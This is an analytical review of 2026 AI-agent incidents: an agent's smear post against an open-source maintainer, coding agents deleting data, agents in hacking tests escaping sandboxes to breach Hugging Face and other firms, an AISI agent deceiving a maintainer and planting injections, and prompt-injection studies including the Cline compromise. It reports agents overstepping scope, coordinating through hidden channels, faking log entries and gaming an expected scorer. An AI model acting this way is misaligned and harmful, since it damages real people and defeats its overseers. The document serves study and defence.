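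In his series of posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun, and its anonymous operator came forward in mid-February. He called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer, separate from his own files), gave the agent its own accounts, switched between models from different companies and supervised the agent very little.

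The agent's loop helps explain this behaviour. Shambaugh's refusal went into the prompt like the result of any other action. The agent still hadn't got its code accepted, and it had an account through which it could publish. Its standing instructions may also have encouraged confrontation. The operator has said that the configuration files contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and that he can't tell which model introduced or changed some of them. If a model did write those lines, the agent had edited its own standing instructions. But without a log from just before the post, the lines' influence on it is only a reasonable guess.

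The proposal, the refusal and the reply are all public, so the sequence of events is clear. How much the agent decided for itself is less certain, because that depends on the word of an anonymous operator who has an obvious reason to distance himself from the post. If he told the agent to write it, the case is ordinary misuse. It is also hard to say whose model produced the text, because the model changed frequently.

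Shambaugh calls the affair the first case of its kind and thinks it raises serious concerns about agents that carry out blackmail threats. The affair is good evidence that a lightly supervised agent can publish a personal attack on someone who gets in its way. It is weaker evidence about blackmail, because the agent published the attack without first threatening to do so unless Shambaugh complied.

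The isolated machine protected the operator's files but not Shambaugh, because the agent harmed him through accounts the operator had deliberately given it. Narrower credentials could have let the agent propose code without letting it publish blog posts. If the operator had also wanted it to blog, he could have read each post before the agent published it.

### Model failure or access-control failure?

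People who study these cases disagree about what went wrong. Some blame the models for choosing actions that no sensible assistant would choose. Others say that models make mistakes like any other software, and they blame whoever let a mistake reach live data.

Vaughan argues for access control, saying that every reported GPT-5.6 deletion happened in full-access mode, with neither Codex's sandbox nor its approval steps in place. OpenAI's documentation from March 2026 supports his reasoning. In the standard automatic setting, Codex could change files in its working folder but had to ask before editing anything outside it, so it normally could not have changed a home directory without approval.

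Sottiaux's claim is weaker than Vaughan's, however, because he says only that the deletions "most commonly" occurred without these protections. Some users may also have entered full-access mode unintentionally, since Renascence reports that OpenAI has closed off a way of doing so. And a working sandbox should prevent most such deletions whatever the quality of the model inside it, so the lack of reported deletions behind the sandbox is evidence that the barrier works but little evidence that the model's judgement is sound.

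Grigorev's case supports the access-control view better. He writes that the incident was his fault because he delegated commands he should have reviewed. Tom's Hardware attributes it to improper supervision, and Fortune (2026) traces it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Claude had advised against the shared setup that put the course platform at risk. Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it, as Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes, but he read the agent's plan and found it reasonable. Because an expert also missed the error, it is weak evidence that the model was unusually reckless. However, the agent replaced the state file without making sure he knew.

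The best evidence for the other view comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report. OpenAI took real coding sessions from its own staff, cut them off partway, and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from the same points. A monitoring system then graded each model's behavior. Sol took "severity 3" actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Both models started from the same situations, so looser permissions can't easily explain the difference.

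The experiment has limits because another model simulated the tools and an automated monitor did the grading. OpenAI also warns that its staff's work differs from that of customers, and says that the absolute rates were low. But the report plausibly attributes the fault to eagerness to finish the task, combined with a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. In one internal case, a user had approved deleting three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the work running on them and may have destroyed unsaved changes.

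A separate OpenAI test measured whether models could finish a job without overwriting a user's changes. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites, but the two matched when the score also required finishing the job. Earlier models received extra cautionary instructions for this test, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them, so Sol's lower score may partly reflect the change in instructions.

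In the virtual-machine case, as in two of the accidents outside OpenAI, the agent met an obstacle and switched to a more drastic method. Grigorev's agent couldn't complete the cleanup, so it ran a command that destroyed everything in the state file. The PocketOS agent responded to a login problem with a deletion. An agent with the same permissions would have avoided the damage by stopping to explain the problem.

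| Case | The agent's error | What let the error do damage | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity drive | Deleted a drive instead of a cache | Turbo mode with access to the whole drive | Both |
| GPT-5.6 Sol home directory | Apparently confused a temporary folder with the user's own | Full access with no sandbox | Both |
| Grigorev's course platform | Swapped the state file and didn't check its contents | Credentials for the live platform and automatic approval | Mainly access control |
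| Replit database | Broke an explicit freeze and gave false advice about recovery | One database for development and live data | Both |
| OpenClaw inbox | Deleted messages after the order to wait had probably dropped out | Permission to delete and no reliable way to stop it remotely | Mainly access control |
| Matplotlib | Attacked a person who had rejected its code | Permission to publish without review | Mainly the model |

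The matplotlib case is the hardest to fit into the access-control view. An operator could have denied the agent access to the blog, but publishing a post is ordinary for an agent, and no permission system can easily distinguish a fair complaint from a smear. In the data-loss cases, the software could have detected the dangerous command from its target, whatever the model's reasons for issuing it.

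Much of the disagreement comes from confusing why an agent attempted an action, which the model's behaviour helps explain, with why the attempt succeeded, which permissions explain. Tassos, who accepted part of the blame for using Turbo mode, sensibly argued on Reddit that the user was responsible for trusting the tool and its creator for building it without guardrails against obviously dangerous commands.

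Access control is the more practical remedy for people who use these agents today, because they can restrict a token immediately but can't retrain the model. Grigorev, for example, no longer lets agents execute Terraform commands or write files for that work. He reads every plan and runs the commands himself, which is much safer but gives up a good part of what people want an agent for.

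## Agents in developers' tests and internal use that reached outside systems

Grigorev could take away his agent's credentials, but that is harder to do when a test is meant to measure how well an agent can break into computers. AI companies and government laboratories run such tests to learn what a model can do before many people have access to it. In a common format, called capture the flag, the tester hides a piece of secret data (the flag) on a machine and asks the agent to break in and retrieve it. The tester treats the correct flag as proof that the agent broke in.

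Classifiers are filters, separate from the model, that stop ordinary customers from using it for hacking. Testers often switch them off to see what the model can do without them. Only the sandbox and the model's own training then keep the test from affecting outsiders. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real companies or people.

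### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes what the agents did to each system. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of their reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

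The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a program with a known flaw, which it must exploit to obtain the flag. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. Many agents shared this service, and they used it to get out of the sandboxes.

The trouble began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training needed a missing file and left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and started leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym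 run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' heavy traffic knocked the service out on 4 July. OpenAI then took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that the people in charge of incident response hadn't grasped the importance of the agents' messages.

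Within about a day of the restart, the agents found a new way to leave messages. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents went into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how to fool a check that didn't exist. Many of them had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, because the assigned flaw didn't allow the attack. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would go through their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so according to Wijk and colleagues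 the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days on ways to fool the scorer they expected.

OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, finding solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The researchers didn't have time to check the labels closely, so the ranking is uncertain, but both motives were clearly common.

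Between 10 and 13 July, the agents combined login credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet with flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran commands on 41 of the worker processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and took production credentials and some internal data. They also gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure, and they took over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a relay. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, before OpenAI knew that anything had happened outside its network.

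Agents also attacked OpenAI itself. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to regain administrator access and then reached OpenAI's cloud systems. That intrusion set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover the rest.

#### What the agents were told and what they wrote

The task instructions clearly told agents to use only the assigned flaw and said they would fail if they used another method. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning traces that the attack was outside the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another explained why it was continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

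A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it said this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

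An agent that reached the message board also read requests and assignments from other agents, and Wijk and colleagues think it may have taken these as instructions. This closely resembles prompt injection, except that the messages came from OpenAI's own agents, which were working on the same set of tasks, and not from an outside attacker. The intrusion therefore counts as rogue. An investigator with only one agent's log could easily misclassify it, because the log might contain an order to attack Hugging Face that no user had written.

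The evidence is much fuller than for the PocketOS deletion. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it, but readers can't check this.

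The researchers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis, because no human team could have read so much text in six days. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The activity logs are also weaker evidence because the agents could tamper with them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of their own tool calls, so that the log recorded one command while the computer ran another, though all the fakes the researchers found were small and obvious tests.

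### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases, all in capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic ran with Irregular, a company that builds such tests. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

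In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and broke into it. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

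In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 found a setup guide with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. Claude created a malicious package under that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI required an email address, so Claude looked for an email provider, and when one asked for a phone number, Claude tried to get money for a number. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude's code sent back that company's credentials, and Claude used them to go further into its systems.

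In the third incident, an internal research model failed to reach its fictional target, then scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It later noticed that the machine had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. This is a reason to expect other such intrusions have gone unreported.

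Anthropic found the fourth case in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review. It dates the case to January 2026 and attributes it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Again, a misconfigured test was connected to the open internet. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the model retrieved credentials, gained administrator access to an outside system, changed settings and read personal information. OffSeq adds that the model assumed its actions were authorised and tried to give up the task once it found its target was unreachable. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has since widened its search to 481 million transcripts and says it found no further cases.

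In all four incidents, Claude worked without other agents and did not try to hide what it had done, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*. In that respect, the incidents are much simpler than the Hugging Face intrusion.

### The AISI incident

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so it had no escape to report. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and it ran seven models on them for a total of 122 runs. The agents could download tools from the internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says both choices were standard in its cybersecurity tests.

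On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. They stopped every run within an hour of declaring an incident, then reviewed all 122. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all taken since 25 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

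Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's attempt to get its code into the project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and posed as several invented people to press a real maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Scientific American reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

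The agent also used prompt injection, planting malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and follow them. AISI reports no evidence of real-world harm from any of the agent's actions. But if a company's coding assistant had followed the instructions, the incident would have been a rogue action at AISI and a prompt injection at the company, with an AI agent as the attacker. The company would have seen only the injection and would probably have assumed that a criminal wrote it.

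Some messages did influence other agents. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to work with any other agent on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found the notes and used them. As at OpenAI, agents that the testers meant to run separately found one another through a service they could all reach.

Harm was avoided mostly because people were careful. A maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. Its monitoring detected the agent from unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began, and nobody was watching the runs live.

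### The cases compared

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Get a flag by exploiting one assigned flaw | Capture a flag in a fictional scenario (first three cases) | Solve a challenge on a simulated network |
| Internet access | Blocked, until agents broke through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off | Classifiers and usual monitoring off (first three cases) | Developers' classifiers off |
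| What the agent was told about scope | Use only the assigned flaw | It was in a simulation with no internet; no limits on where to look (first three cases) | No explicit limits on what to do online; some prompts wrongly implied that only an out-of-scope solution existed |
| Harm | Private code, credentials and data taken; control over parts of Hugging Face's systems | Credentials and data taken; a malicious package ran on 15 systems; settings changed in the fourth case | None found |
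| Attacker's text | None reported; agents acted on one another's messages | None reported | None reported; an agent planted injections for other AI systems |

Text from an outside attacker does not appear to have caused any of these intrusions. The records supporting this are fairly good, because all three organisations had the prompts and transcripts.

All of the agents also ran without protections that customers' agents normally have. Anthropic says its ordinary safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its first three cases. OpenAI says Codex's auto-review mode, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. The companies are describing their own products, but their claims are plausible because a filter designed to stop hacking should detect an attack on a company's servers.

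### Misconfigured tests or a disposition to overstep?

Anthropic calls its first three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". "Harness" is another word for scaffolding, and alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. This may have been easier for OpenAI to admit because a model that it never meant to release did most of the damage, whereas two of Anthropic's first three cases involved named Claude models.

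#### Misconfiguration

Anthropic's explanation fits its own cases well. If the test machines had been offline, as both companies believed, Claude would not have attacked any real systems. It had instructions to break into something but no rule about where to stop. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope.

The Hugging Face intrusion is much harder to explain this way. OpenAI made mistakes, such as giving many agents the same credentials for the package service and letting a run continue after an alert. But it had tried to keep the agents offline, and they got out by finding previously unknown flaws. AISI left the connection open on purpose. Some of its prompts were misconfigured, but AISI found that agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

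A misconfigured test also explains how a model reached outside systems better than it explains what the model did there. Anthropic's internal research model and Opus 4.7 both had internet access by mistake, and both eventually worked out that they were inside a real company's systems, but only one stopped. The exercises were different, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models, but the internet access they shared can't explain why only one stopped.

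#### Impossible tasks

According to OpenAI's figures, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If difficulty had not affected which tasks they discussed, the share should have been near 22%.

This effect may arise partly because agents with impossible tasks keep working after others have finished, which gives them longer to find the message board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed more reasoning. Anthropic's first and third cases also fit the pattern, since Claude looked elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target.

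But an agent with an impossible task can also report that it has failed. Most employers would want that from a person who couldn't open a locked filing cabinet, and would be alarmed if he broke into the office next door to look for a key. Impossible tasks explain why the agents kept searching, but not why so few ruled out methods they had already described as out of scope.

#### Reward for the result alone

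Training may explain that, because a reward that depends only on the result can reinforce a forbidden method as readily as a permitted one. OpenAI found examples in its training records. In one, an agent had to make a post on a test social media site show a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI also found that this sort of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the internal research model.

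This is good evidence because it comes from before the intrusion and involves much the same behaviour. It isn't conclusive, because other things also change during training. A better test would be to train a second copy of the model without rewarding such shortcuts and compare the two.

Reward for results also doesn't easily explain how much the agents helped one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent with a large budget left wrote that giving up its run would help the team but forfeit its own chance, and it eventually agreed to do so. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and that the habit carried over to unofficial channels. This is plausible, and it would mean the intrusion came from at least two behaviors the model had learned,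 cheating and cooperation.

The National CIO Review reports that Anthropic still doesn't know exactly what causes the behaviour in its cases, though extra alignment training can reduce it.

#### Belief that the setting was fictional

An agent that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is simulated is making a factual mistake, and a correct prompt might be enough to fix it. These tests normally include realistic details, so Claude had some excuse for thinking that real websites were part of the simulation.

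The transcripts show that the mistake wasn't always so innocent. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then talked itself out of this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. When strangers' machines started installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise. People often reason this way when they want to believe something, accepting weak evidence for the convenient answer and never rechecking it. Whatever causes the pattern in a model, if working on the task helped create the belief that the environment was staged, that belief isn't an entirely separate cause.

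According to The National CIO Review, Anthropic then tested how much the belief mattered by changing a test transcript to make the possibility of real harm clearer. The model kept attacking while acknowledging that possibility. This is fairly strong evidence that the false belief is only part of the explanation. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Mythos 5's recklessness worries Anthropic most.

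The idea that agents believed the situation was fictional explains even less about the Hugging Face incident. Agents there referred to real breaches and real researchers, and one described its find as a "massive real HF security breach artifact". AISI is still undecided about its own case. Its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), refers to "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", and AISI says the evidence is mixed on when the agent understood that they were real.

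#### A disposition to overstep

The remaining possibility is that some models tend to exceed their authority whenever it helps with a task. A model can have this tendency without being hostile. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal, and AISI says its agents were trying to solve the challenge. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its account of the intrusion, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

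AISI's runs are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because it tested seven models on the same two ranges with the same open connection. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models never did in a combined 44 runs. Mythos 5 was also involved in the PyPI attack and Sol in the Hugging Face case, so the pattern is hard to attribute to one laboratory's bad setup.

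However, weaker models may have stayed within bounds only because they weren't capable of going outside them. The runs also weren't fully independent, because later agents found and used what an earlier one had left on GitHub. Pinsent Masons notes that AISI hadn't told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. The runs therefore measure how models behave without such rules rather than how often they break them.

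The setting also has a very large effect on the tendency. After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its ExploitGym task. With the software and system prompt that Codex customers get, which encourage the model to stay within bounds, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its level under the sparse prompts OpenAI uses for research. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it changed the software and the prompt together, so the prompt's wording may not explain the whole drop. Still, the tendency depends on the conditions, and anyone who cites a model's behaviour in a test should say which conditions it ran under.

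Misconfiguration and disposition can therefore both help explain an incident, to degrees that vary by case. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 accidentally got into a real company's systems and knowingly stayed. The evidence for a disposition is much stronger for OpenAI's research model, because its agents broke through a barrier, described their actions as out of scope and carried on, after training that had sometimes rewarded the same habits. AISI's case falls between the two, though METR's planned review could change that assessment if the transcripts show when the agent realised that the maintainer was a real person.

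## Prompt injection outside the laboratory

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text for an agent to read, whereas no outside attacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face and other companies during tests. The public record of prompt injection mixes three different situations. In some cases, a researcher has proved that an attack works on a real product. In others, someone has put instructions on a live website, and nobody knows whether any agent followed them. In a few, an agent apparently followed the instructions and a real person or company was harmed as a result. News reports often call all three "attacks", so it helps to check which one a report describes.

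### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

EchoLeak, the planted-email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, became public in June 2025. The security company Aim Security showed that an attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could pull that email into the prompt along with the company's private documents. Copilot's answer could then pass private information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. It was in the best position to check this, but it also had an interest in reporting that no customers were affected.

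The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration involving agents that work in a web browser. A user asks the agent to summarise a product's reviews, one of which contains text that the agent mistakes for part of the page's structure. When the agent tries to click "Read More", it clicks "Buy Now" instead and places an order the user did not want. Researchers from two universities and the company Largosoft made this work on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.

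Claude in Chrome asks the user for permission before it clicks, but the request doesn't identify which element it will click, so a user who expects the agent to open a review has little reason to refuse.

The planted review contains a false claim rather than an order, so it isn't prompt injection as defined here. The agent carries out the user's task as if the claim were true. An investigator who searched the log for suspicious orders would miss the review, but removing it and running the task again should still reveal the cause.

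TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how another team, at Salt Labs, attacked Manus, a general-purpose agent that users can connect to their email. Manus recognised a plainly worded malicious instruction in an email and warned the account's owner. When the researchers disguised the instruction, Manus ran the attached code while processing the email and warned the owner only afterwards. The code was harmless, but a warning that late would not have stopped a theft, though it could have helped the owner clean up. Its developer has since patched the flaw.

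Such demonstrations are now frequent. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four research teams that each broke AI agents in a different way within ten days in July. This is good evidence that the weakness is widespread, but we can infer little from it about how often criminals exploit it, because researchers pick their targets, can keep trying until something works, and gain a reputation by publishing.

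### Planted text on live websites

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for prompt injections in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their sample covered 1.2 billion page addresses on 24.8 million sites. They searched it for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Many of these were in tutorials or articles about prompt injection. After reviewing the matches with automatic grouping and manual checks, they kept 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

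That is about eight pages per million. An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across one roughly every three and a half years. But agents don't browse at random, and the researchers found higher rates on some kinds of site, including job listings and shops. They also consider their count a lower bound, because it misses unusual wording, other languages and pages behind a login.

The paper's headline figures are higher, at 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, because they include results from Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet. The researchers retrieved only results from these services that already matched their phrases, so the extra cases help to show what people plant but can't be used to calculate how common injections are.

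| What the planted text tries to do | Injections | Share of the 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI produce useless or corrupted output | 8,469 | 55% |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Make the AI run a damaging command | 157 | 1% |
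| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 | Under 0.1% |

One injection can have several purposes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The most common text is a command for the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, which would spoil a summary but wouldn't steal money. About 80% of the injections were in the site operator's own material, and only 1.4% were in comments or other user contributions. The typical author therefore seems to be a website owner who dislikes automated visitors, rather than a criminal who added text to someone else's page.

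About half of the injections were in headers, the technical information a server sends before a page. An agent that receives only the page's text would never read them, so even eight pages in a million may overstate how often an agent receives planted text from the public web.

Google ran a similar search on later editions of Common Crawl, each containing 2–3 billion pages, and reported the results in April 2026. It looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each passage and had people check the results. It found pranks, requests to add helpful context to AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to drive agents away. One site tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finished loading. Only a few injections aimed to steal data, and at least one of those looked like an experiment by the website's author. Others told the agent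 to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought the simple example it examined was unlikely to succeed.

Google reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it didn't publish the number of injections in each category. The rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The result supports Google's view that interest is growing, but the scale is unknown. It also isn't fully independent of the count by Khodayari and colleagues, because both teams searched the same archive for similar phrases.

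Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, analyzed data from its own systems and found that attempts to produce irrelevant output were the most common, at 28.6% of detections. Attempts to destroy data came second, at 14.2%. In the table above, damaging commands make up 1%. The two groups used different sources and sorted cases differently, and Palo Alto Networks gives percentages without a total. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share of all planted text that is destructive.

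Palo Alto Networks also rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has limited information about which techniques succeed. A hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database therefore counts as "critical" even if every agent ignores it. The company's longest analysis is of a page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount. The scammers had hidden instructions on the page to persuade an AI that reviews advertisements to approve it, and the researchers found a page with 24 injection attempts. Yet the company knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on an ad-checking system in use. Its claim that attackers are "actively" weaponising prompt injection fairly describes what they are trying to do, but the evidence doesn't show that they are succeeding.

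Separate reports may also describe the same planted text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten examples found by the security company Forcepoint. One tells an agent to send $5,000 through a PayPal link. Palo Alto Networks had already described an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, so adding the two lists together might count the same instruction twice. Forcepoint's researcher argues that the exact amount and link show that whoever wrote the instruction wanted immediate payment. That is reasonable, but showing that anyone lost money would require a payment record.

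The same caution applies to the sites on which the security company Zscaler found hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026). Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns behind such pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some authors share tools.

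Microsoft (2026) found that ordinary companies also plant instructions, in their case behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button opens an AI assistant with a prewritten request that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores this instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

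The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, makes a small error by reporting this count of prompts as "over 50 companies". Neither number measures how many assistants stored the instruction, or how many people bought something they otherwise wouldn't have.

### The Cline package

The unauthorised February 2026 release of Cline, an open-source coding agent, affected real users. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers had set up a second agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort issues (bug reports and requests) on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.

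Adnan Khan, a security researcher, noticed the danger within days. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) explains that an attacker could write an issue title that led the agent to run the attacker's program. The agent's machine had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a store of temporary files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. By tampering with those files, the attacker could reach the publishing job and steal its tokens. Some of those tokens could also publish the versions that ordinary customers install.

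Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and got no useful reply to several further messages. He published his findings on 9 February. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, says the company removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. However, it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript software, and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to hold working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline told him it had revoked all the old tokens.

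On 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, the agent that deleted emails from Summer Yue's inbox. The package stayed available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000, although one machine can download a package more than once. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

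The harm was limited. Cline says that nobody accessed users' data and that OpenClaw is legitimate software that poses no security risk. The claim about OpenClaw understates the risk, because an agent with wide access to a computer is a risk to anyone who doesn't know it is there. An attacker could also have used the same token to deliver a program that stole passwords.

Four different weaknesses contributed to this result, and only one of them was prompt injection:

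| Step | Kind of weakness | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The sorting agent obeys an issue title and runs an attacker's program | Prompt injection | Khan showed that it was possible; probable in the actual attack |
| Tampered files reach the publishing job | Ordinary flaw in how Cline built its software | Khan found suspicious failures in the job between 31 January and 3 February |
| An outsider obtains the npm token, which still works after 9 February | Stolen credential and a failed attempt to revoke it | Cline confirms that the token was exposed and that it deleted the wrong one |
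| Version 2.3.0 installs OpenClaw on users' machines | Unauthorised software package | Cline compared the package with the previous version |

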